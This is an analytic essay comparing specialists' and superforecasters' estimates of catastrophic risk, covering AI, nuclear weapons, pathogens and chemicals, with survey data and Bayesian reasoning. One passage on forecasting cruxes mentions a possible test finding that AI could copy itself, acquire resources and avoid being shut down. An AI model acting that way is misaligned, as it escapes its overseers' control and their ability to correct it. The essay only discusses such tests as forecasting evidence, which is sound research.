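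Comparing people with the same training but different employers gives a better test, and researchers on chemical risk have done this.

### Specialists who worry less than the public

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shortened version of a 1992 article, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. The specialists were much less worried about chemicals than the public was. Four in ten members of the public said they did everything they could to avoid chemicals in their daily lives, and three in ten did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of one in ten million was too small to worry about.

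Toxicologists pay attention to dose, since any substance is harmful in a large enough amount. Many members of the public, by contrast, treated chemicals as either safe or dangerous, and thought that even a small exposure to a dangerous one was almost certain to cause harm. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found the same inattention to dose among the Canadian public. In this field, people who study a hazard seem to learn why most exposures do little damage.

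Toxicologists in industry considered chemicals more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. They were slightly more confident that animal tests predict effects on people, but tended to be less confident when a test found that a chemical caused cancer. This pattern looks like the influence of employers' interests, because a general view about animal tests should apply whatever the result. Selection may still explain part of the difference, since people who are comfortable with chemicals are more likely to take jobs in the chemical industry.

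Scientists' views on nuclear waste also vary with their field and employer. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) studied 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same ones as in the Colorado and New Mexico survey. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants or for federal organisations or private laboratories.

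Knowledge could explain the difference between fields, because physicists know more about containing radioactive material and biologists know more about what happens if it escapes. It is harder to see why university physicists would know of dangers that physicists at private laboratories don't. Selection and incentives are more plausible explanations for that difference, though the survey provides no way to distinguish them.

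#### Doubts about comparing experts with the public

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies comparing experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones failed to separate expertise from social and demographic differences that also affect how people see risk.

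In the toxicology survey, men and people with more education were somewhat less worried about chemicals than other members of the public. The toxicologists were probably better educated and more often male than the average Portland resident, so they would likely have been less worried even without training in toxicology. Education probably can't explain the whole difference, since college graduates among the public answered only slightly more like the toxicologists than other people did.

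Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, followed this up by testing accuracy. Professional risk assessors and laypeople judged how likely various lethal events were, and both groups ranked them quite well. Wright and colleagues question whether experts deserve their reputation for better judgement about the size of risks. But these were familiar causes of death, which laypeople have had far more opportunity to learn about than engineered pandemics.

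The same criticism applies to the tournament. Its experts were much more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meeting, so the own-field gap may partly reflect membership of a social movement. The chemical studies do not contradict the tournament, because they compared specialists with the public. Nuclear specialists also gave lower estimates than the public, and superforecasters were not asked about pesticides.

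### People who build a technology and people who guard against it

Selection should push risk estimates in opposite directions among people who build advanced AI and people who work on its safety. Someone who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has strong reasons not to build it and to work on making it safe. Kestin and Soares compare their audience with AI researchers and mention that the researchers' choice of career may have made their estimates too low.

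In the earlier model, if the least worried tenth of people build the disputed technology and the most worried tenth guard against it, the builders' median estimate is about 0.0023% and the guards' is 4.4%, almost 2,000 times as high. For the less disputed hazard, the guards' median is 44 times the builders'.

Real differences are much smaller. Published machine-learning researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, and AI safety researchers gave about 30% for a broader outcome. This difference is in the expected direction, as are the differences by employer among toxicologists and nuclear scientists. But the two roles overlap more in AI than in most fields. Some people join AI companies because they are worried and want to influence how the companies build the technology, and some of the most alarming public estimates have come from company staff.

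The mix of experts complicates comparisons between fields. Nuclear surveys seldom reach the people who design warheads, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament's experts included people in industry with a strong record in frontier AI or biological research. If the AI group contained more people who build the technology than the nuclear group did, its median would have been lower than that of a group made up only of people who work to prevent harm. This may be another reason the AI gap was hardly larger than the nuclear one.

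## How knowledge and the wording of questions change an estimate

Selection and incentives could raise specialists' estimates above other people's even if specialists knew nothing extra. But specialists do know more about their hazard, which is the best defence of their higher estimates. A nuclear specialist may have studied how past false alarms nearly led to a launch, and a virologist may know of a laboratory technique that no superforecaster has heard of. If such facts make a disaster more likely than it looks to outsiders, the estimates differ because specialists have information that outsiders lack.

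If specialists give higher estimates because they know facts that outsiders don't, then outsiders who spend enough time with them should learn those facts and raise their own estimates towards the specialists' figure. The specialists should have less reason to change their estimates, because they already knew the facts.

### Two attempts to reach agreement

In the 2022 tournament, the two groups had four months to learn from each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive attempt in April and May 2023. The 22 participants were the same people whose forecasts for the next thousand years were so similar.

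| Project and outcome by 2100 | Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, extinction through AI | AI specialists | 6% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| 2023 project, existential catastrophe through AI | Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| | Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

In the tournament, the superforecasters lowered their estimate and the specialists halved theirs. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger put little weight on this change. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the specialists. Neither caveat supports the information defence, under which the superforecasters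 should have become more worried.

Karger saw some people change a forecast after someone else reminded them of a fact, but these exchanges had little effect on the median forecasts for the largest risks.

The organisers kept pathogen catastrophe and extinction out of the debate, so the tournament didn't test the defence for those risks. Even in an open debate, a biorisk specialist who knew an easy way to start a pandemic would have good reason not to explain it to strangers. The largest gap in the tournament is therefore on the topic where specialists could most plausibly have had information they didn't share.

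For the 2023 project, the organisers chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

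Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well. So the sceptics understood the argument for how AI might cause a catastrophe and still put the probability at about one in a thousand. A specialist could reply that years of work teach things that nobody can pass on in 80 hours. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, although nobody has tried.

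The organisers also chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and people with less settled opinions may be easier to persuade. Most newcomers at the Harvard talk about AI risk did become more worried, but a one-sided presentation could explain that as easily as greater knowledge could.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

The participants in the 2023 project also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect for a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, whose forecasts began 22.7 percentage points apart. The pair expected the answer to bring them about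 1.2 points closer, or 5% of the gap.

The sceptics' forecasts show why the expected effect is so small. They put the chance of such a finding at about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For these figures to be consistent, their estimate if METR finds nothing, *x*, has to satisfy

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x*

which makes *x* about 0.09%. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if the tests found these abilities, but they were almost sure that they would end up where they started. Rosenberg and colleagues add that two sides who disagree this much probably have no single question that would settle the matter. If they had one, they would already disagree less.

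The groups agreed about some developments that might seem decisive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But their median estimates of when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started by observing that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Both sides knew about these extinctions but disagreed about how relevant they were to AI, and knowing more about machine learning doesn't obviously settle that disagreement.

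### Explanations for the failure to agree

Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement in the tournament would be puzzling if the participants had sifted the evidence carefully, as ideal reasoners would, but less so if people with limited time and attention mostly looked for support for what they already believed. They also report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. People who assume others privately share their belief have less reason to question it. The same habits could equally have kept the superforecasters' estimates low.

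Some participants blamed the format for how little the groups changed their estimates. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, losing motivation as the work piled up, and never getting to know a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had never had a really productive argument in a comment thread and wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. These complaints are reasonable, but the 2023 project offered video calls and far more structure, and the groups hardly changed their estimates there either.

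Different starting beliefs could also keep people apart, even if everyone reasons well. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a specialist puts it at 25%. Both then learn something that is three times as likely to be true if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies each person's odds by three:

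sceptic: 1/999 × 3 = 3/999, or about 0.3%

specialist: 1/3 × 3 = 1, or 50%

They have treated the evidence the same way, but the difference between their estimates has doubled from about 25 percentage points to about 50. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, and few arguments about the year 2100 are that strong.

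There is also no agreed way to choose the starting belief. A forecaster usually begins with a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one in question, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters choose this class by intuition. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies will start low, and someone who compares it with the arrival of humans will start high. If this is the main reason for the gap on AI, the specialists' higher figure doesn't come from special knowledge, though it isn't necessarily a mistake.

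People also tend to change their minds too little, even when they have clear evidence. *Expert Political Judgment*, an online summary of Philip Tetlock's book, reports how far experts revised their beliefs after events surprised them. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, while "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, moved only 19% as far and in some exercises moved in the wrong direction. These experts had seen what happened, whereas the tournament's participants had only each other's arguments.

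People may also change their estimates when their peers do. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI. This could be conformity, but the researchers think it more likely that if people the participants trust changed their minds, participants would take it as a sign that those people had learned something important.

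### How detail can inflate a probability

Specialists may give higher estimates because they can describe a disaster in more detail. Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose in *Support Theory* that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people generally judge the longer description more probable.

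In the theory, a judgement depends on how much support, meaning evidence that comes to mind, a person finds for a hypothesis *H* and for its alternative *A*:

judged probability of *H* = *s*(*H*) / (*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*))

Splitting a hypothesis into its components, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its total support. Suppose someone considers whether an engineered pathogen will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and finds 1 unit of support for it and 99 against. Their estimate is 1%. They then think separately about an attack by a state, an attack by terrorists and an escape from a laboratory, and find 0.8, 0.7 and 1 units of support. The total for the hypothesis is now 2.5:

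2.5 / (2.5 + 99) ≈ 2.5%

The estimate is now about two and a half times as high, although the person has learned nothing new. If they also list ways the world could avoid a catastrophe, such as early detection, quarantine and a fast vaccine, support for the alternative might rise by the same factor, from 99 to 247.5. The estimate would then return to 1% (2.5 / 250).

Listing specific scenarios distorts an estimate when a person does it more for one outcome than for the other. Someone who spends a career listing ways a pandemic could start may well do this, but a specialist in vaccines or disease surveillance spends just as much time on ways to stop one.

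#### Tests on physicians

Professional training doesn't prevent the effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first half gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while the second half gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%.

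In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

Only one of the four can happen, so the total should have been 100%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

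A third test rules out the explanation that people overestimate whatever a researcher asks them about. Among 149 medical students who read the same case, half gave the man a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay and the other half gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, which add up to 99%. With only two possibilities, both equally specific, the overestimation disappears. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people neglect possibilities that nobody has named.

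This effect could explain some of the own-field gap, but how much is unclear. The longer list at Stanford raised the odds of "none of the above" from even to about 2.2 to 1. In the tournament, AI specialists put the odds of extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did, so an effect the size of the one at Stanford would account for only part of the gap. But the Stanford list added just three diagnoses, and a specialist may have dozens of routes to disaster in mind, so the effect on specialists could be larger.

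#### Scenarios

Tetlock found similar errors among political experts in exercises described in the same book. After they had imagined detailed scenarios for a country's future, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. Foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs because they found it easier to take each scenario seriously. Superforecasters may be partly protected, because some participants in the tournaments where Tetlock's team identified them were warned about this mistake in training.

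A total probability above 1 reveals the error. This check doesn't work for extinction estimates because they are so small that a forecaster could inflate the probability of every route to extinction tenfold and still reach a total of only a few per cent.

The 2022 tournament allows a different check. If naming the hazards separately had inflated the estimates, their sum should exceed the estimate for a catastrophe from any cause. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons and the two kinds of pathogen add up to 7.9%, below their median of 9% for any cause. The specialists' estimates of their own hazards add up to 23.9%, above the median of 20% for any cause among all the experts. This excess is in the direction that support theory predicts, but it is small, and a different group of specialists supplied each figure. Medians for separate hazards also needn't add up to the median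 for any cause, and the any-cause question covered unnamed dangers.

### Physicians who see their own specialty

In *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003) tested something closer to the own-field effect. They gave four patient cases to each of 32 board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine. The physicians reasoned aloud, and the researchers analysed both what they said and the probabilities they gave.

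The physicians tended to favour diagnoses from their own field even when a case came from outside it. They thought of more diagnoses within their subspecialty than outside it, and gave those diagnoses higher probabilities. Training and daily experience are likelier causes than people choosing a field because they already worry about it, since physicians don't choose cardiology because they think most illness is heart disease. Training and experience could also affect people who study catastrophes.

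A physician's habit of expecting the disease they specialise in may be sensible in the clinic. Most patients see a cardiologist because another doctor suspected a heart problem, so a cardiologist who expects heart disease will usually be right. The habit causes errors when an experimenter presents a different kind of patient. People who study human extinction, by contrast, have no past cases to generalise from.

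Diagnosis also involves choosing among rival explanations for something that has already happened. The closest equivalent in the catastrophe surveys is the 2024 question about which rivalry would be the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe, if one occurred. Specialists on Korea rated their own region as only modestly more likely to be the cause than other nuclear specialists did. A difference of that size could change the ranking of causes with close estimates, but it is much smaller than most of the gaps between specialists and superforecasters.

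Specialists in other fields may also be a poor standard of comparison. *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses* reports that medical specialists who practise outside their area diagnose less efficiently than generalists and provide lower-quality care, even after adjusting for how ill the patients are. By analogy, an AI specialist's estimate of nuclear risk might be worse than a superforecaster's. If so, nuclear specialists' agreement with experts in other fields about catastrophe is weaker evidence than it seems that the nuclear specialists are right.

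### Routes that outsiders leave out

Another interpretation of the Stanford result favours specialists. The doctors with the short list may have forgotten about appendicitis, in which case their 50% was too low and the longer list corrected it. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that unpacking can both remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and draw extra attention to ones they already knew. The heart-attack case shows the second effect alone, because no physician needs reminding that a patient might live for one to ten years.

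A superforecaster who has never heard of a route to disaster may leave it out of their estimate. Suppose there are ten independent routes to extinction through some hazard, each with a probability of 0.3%. A specialist who knows all ten will estimate about 3%. An outsider who knows only three, and allows nothing for the rest, will estimate 0.9%. The own-field gap is then 3.3, even though the specialist is right and the outsider's estimate is too low.

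Careful outsiders seem to make some allowance for causes they haven't thought of. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%, about twice the sum of their estimates for the named causes. It is unknown whether they made a similar allowance for unfamiliar ways each named hazard could cause extinction.

The information defence and support theory both imply that an outsider who hears about more routes to catastrophe should become more worried. During the tournament, the superforecasters spent months reading arguments about AI, but their median estimate of the risk fell. They may have found the routes implausible, or heard enough about obstacles and safeguards to offset them. Either way, ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for their low final estimate of AI risk. It remains a reasonable explanation for their 0.01% estimate for engineered pathogens, because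 they made that estimate without an organised debate about extinction.

### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can change estimates by far more than specialists and outsiders differ. In the survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the tournament, the institute first asked for probabilities as percentages. It then showed members of the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in *X*". The median answers fell by a factor of more than 500,000.

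| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Through AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Some retellings give 1 in 30 million for extinction from any cause, but that is the figure for AI.

The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change affected the estimates. Readers of the institute's announcement suggested ways to find out, such as giving the same rare events as percentages, or asking for odds after a list of fairly common events. People may lean towards numbers between 1 and 99 when asked for a percentage, and may think of lotteries when asked for odds.

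The lower answers aren't necessarily better. When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger could not tell whether they had a poor sense of small probabilities or wanted to say that the risk was very low. If they meant "very low", neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is a good measure of what they believed. Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction through AI and put the chance at about 15%.

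Examples can improve an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked this way because the true probability is unknown.

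Specialists' answers would not necessarily fall as sharply. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute hadn't tried the second format on specialists or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups. Most of the specialists had already formed considered views about these risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The specialists' tiny estimate for extinction from natural causes also suggests that they could use very small numbers without a list of rare events to guide them.

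The reader who had raised the issue replied that even a smaller effect might lower superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. The AI specialists' 3% would then become 0.0003% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 0.00038%, so the own-field gap would vanish. If the new wording lowered both groups' estimates by the same factor, the specialists' estimate would still be 7.9 times the superforecasters', however small the probabilities became.

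## What resolved forecasts show about who is more accurate

When two groups give different probabilities for the same event, at least one of them is wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. People normally find out by waiting for the outcome, which hardly works for human extinction, even if they wait until 2100.

Suppose a reader trusts the AI specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally, and AI has not caused extinction by 2100. The specialists gave that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence in the specialists should fall from 50% to

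0.97 / (0.97 + 0.9962) ≈ 49.3%

The evidence would favour the superforecasters over the specialists by 20 to 1 only if about 112 worlds like this one all avoided extinction from AI. If AI did cause extinction, almost nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so any score that people calculate will favour the lower forecast, whichever was better.

Knowing an outcome doesn't settle how likely it was. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* compares two estimates of the danger during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy thought the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war had been between one in three and even. Twenty-six years after the crisis, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the chance of nuclear war at up to 1 in 100. Both men had helped manage the crisis and knew how it ended, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty.

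Karger and colleagues propose two substitutes for scoring long-range forecasts against outcomes. The first uses early-warning indicators, which are short-range questions whose answers should correlate strongly with the long-range outcome but only weakly with each other. The second is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers and gives results within days. They call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps predict things that people can check. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed provide some further evidence.

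### The tournament's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. That difference could easily be due to chance. Specialists answering questions in their own field did about as well overall as superforecasters.

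Both groups did far better than the educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This is a reason to give the public's estimates of extinction risk less weight, but it doesn't show whether those estimates are too high or too low.

The groups tied overall, but their accuracy differed clearly on AI. Four questions were about what AI systems would achieve: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

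| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** | **2.5** |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 that the specialists understood that pace better. But all four followed from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single outcome, the odds are only about 2 or 4 to 1, depending on which question is used. The true strength of the evidence is somewhere between these figures. This evidence is about how fast AI improves, which is only one part of how dangerous it is.

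The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the specialists' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The specialists had expected 60 times as much and the superforecasters 32 times as much.

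Specialists expected faster technological change in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI, where change was fast. In climate, they overestimated progress on cheap hydrogen and effective carbon capture, which would make climate change less dangerous, so their errors don't look like alarmism. A tendency to expect one's own field to advance quickly would explain both results, since it raises estimates of AI risk but lowers estimates of climate risk.

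#### Accuracy and long-range worry

The institute also divided participants into four groups by their short-range accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and worry were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This evidence does not show that either worried or unworried participants were better forecasters.

There might still be a real relationship that 38 questions are too few to detect. Any correlation with skill would look weaker because skill was measured imprecisely and the participants were fairly similar in skill. Most of the questions also test a different ability from the one needed to forecast extinction. Someone can be very good at telling a 20% chance from a 70% chance but unable to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

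Testing that second ability takes a great many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of the events happens. The chance of this result is 37% under the first forecaster's probabilities (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 90% under the second's (0.999¹⁰⁰), so the 100 questions favour the second forecaster by odds of only about 2.5 to 1.

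Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individuals, but even the medians did not clearly beat the rule that extended trends. A rule that always predicts no change would also give extinction a probability of zero, and its record on that question would always look perfect because no one would survive an extinction to record the error.

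The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the specialists by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91) if he doesn't.

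*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These tournaments would show sooner which group best judges the pace of AI. The paper also describes using short-range records to judge accuracy on long-range questions as an open problem.

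### Forecasters who predict each other well

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted other people's views, measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates for every source of risk it asked about. For AI catastrophe by 2100, the top fifth of AI specialists on this measure gave a median of 3%, compared with 12% for all AI specialists. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 1.82%, compared with 2.13% for all superforecasters. The specialists' median was therefore 1.6 times the superforecasters' among the top scorers and 5.6 times in the full groups.

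If people with high reciprocal scores are also better at judging the future, the superforecasters' figures deserve more trust. Hadshar cites some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. Since high scorers gave low risk estimates, short-range accuracy should probably correlate with low estimates too, but it did not in the tournament's resolved questions. The first two correlations don't guarantee the third, especially if they are weak, but the result makes it less likely that high scorers gave low estimates because they were more accurate.

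People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This would lower their reciprocal scores whether or not their worry was justified.

For example, two AI specialists might be asked to guess the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk, which is 0.38%. One believes the risk is 3% and the other 30%. If each guesses halfway between their own belief and that median, on a logarithmic scale, the first will guess 1.1% and the second 3.4%. The first scores better without knowing more about AI or superforecasters. Superforecasters have a further advantage because they are familiar with each other's views.

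### Long AI timelines and low risk estimates

If superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, they may have given low extinction estimates mainly because they expected dangerous AI to arrive late or not at all. A survey after the tournament can be used to test this, because it asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation of society. A second version assumed "transformative AI" instead, defined as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year.

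| Assumption | Extinction by | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Own-field gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (extinction through AI) | 2100 | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples when they assume that AGI arrives by 2070. In the same survey, they gave AGI by that date a median probability of only 13%. Treating these medians as one person's beliefs makes it possible to calculate *x*, the risk that remains if AGI does not arrive by 2070:

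0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × *x*

so *x* is about 0.11%. Someone who accepted these answers but thought AGI by 2070 was 80% likely would then estimate the risk at

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.11% ≈ 0.82%

That is nearly four times the superforecasters' figure, so their long timelines are a good reason to think their figure is too low. But even if they were certain that AGI would arrive, their figure would rise only to 1%, half the specialists' estimate without that assumption. The specialists' estimate also rises, to 6%, when they assume the same. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after AGI arrives, which surprising test scores will not settle directly.

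Extending the deadline to 2200 narrows the gap much more. The superforecasters' estimate triples, from 1% to 3%, while the specialists' rises only from 6% to 7%. The specialists seem to think that if AGI kills everyone, it will probably do so within a few decades, whereas the superforecasters put most of the danger in the following century.

However, some of the fourfold increase may come from a change of wording. The original question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later one was about "human extinction" and didn't specify a cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%, so the later answers, read literally, suggest that AGI would add nothing to the total risk. But most respondents probably had AI in mind, since the question began by assuming AGI. The specialists' answers are also uncertain, because only about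 two dozen of them took part.

### Specialists' warnings that have come due

The deadlines for some older warnings from specialists have passed. The best known of these warnings came from *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), one of the polls of nuclear specialists that had no comparison group. Lugar, then a US senator, sent questions to 132 people whose opinions he valued, and 85 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security answered. He did not present the result as a scientific poll.

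| Attack somewhere in the world | Median, five years | Median, ten years | Mean, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" that affects a major part of a city | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects later references to the survey. Many quoted the mean of 29% for a nuclear attack rather than the median of 20%, which made the typical specialist sound more worried. *Wall Street Journal* columnist Carl Bialik argued in 2005 that arms experts naturally overstate risk because doing so increases the value of their expertise.

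No nuclear attack took place in the ten years that followed, but this is weak evidence for Bialik's view. Suppose a reader in 2005 had considered a specialist's 30% and a sceptic's 3% equally credible. The reader's confidence in the specialist should have fallen from 50% to

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.97) ≈ 42%

It would take about nine independent non-events like this one to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1.

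People often treat quiet years as stronger evidence against a risk estimate than they are. If the four kinds of attack in the survey were independent, the specialists' median estimates implied a 52% chance that none would happen in five years, so a quiet period was the most likely result even if the specialists were right. Yet in December 2009, Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid.

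Combining the ten-year forecasts gives somewhat stronger evidence. None of the nuclear, biological or dirty-bomb attacks described had happened by 2015. This leaves out the chemical question, which is harder to judge because "major" was undefined. If the three risks were independent, the specialists' medians implied a 38% chance of no such attacks. Probabilities a tenth as large implied a 92% chance, so the evidence favours the lower probabilities by 2.4 to 1. Lugar noted that the risks were connected, which makes a decade without attacks more likely under the specialists' estimates and weakens the evidence against them.

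The specialists' forecasts of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons turned out much worse. Their median forecast was four new nuclear states in ten years and six in twenty. By 2025 there had been at most one, North Korea, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Only three of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question had expected fewer than two. The specialists clearly overestimated a danger in their own field. Later specialists may not make the same error, since the nuclear specialists surveyed in 2024 expected less proliferation than superforecasters did.

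#### Individual forecasts

Scouras lists predictions of nuclear terrorism by individual specialists. In 2004 William Perry, a former US defence secretary, gave it even odds within a decade. In 2005 David Albright put the chance at less than 1% over ten years, and in 2007 Matthew Bunn calculated a 29% chance within a decade. All these periods have passed without such an attack, so Albright would have the best score. Specialists can disagree so widely that it makes little sense to treat them as having a single view to correct.

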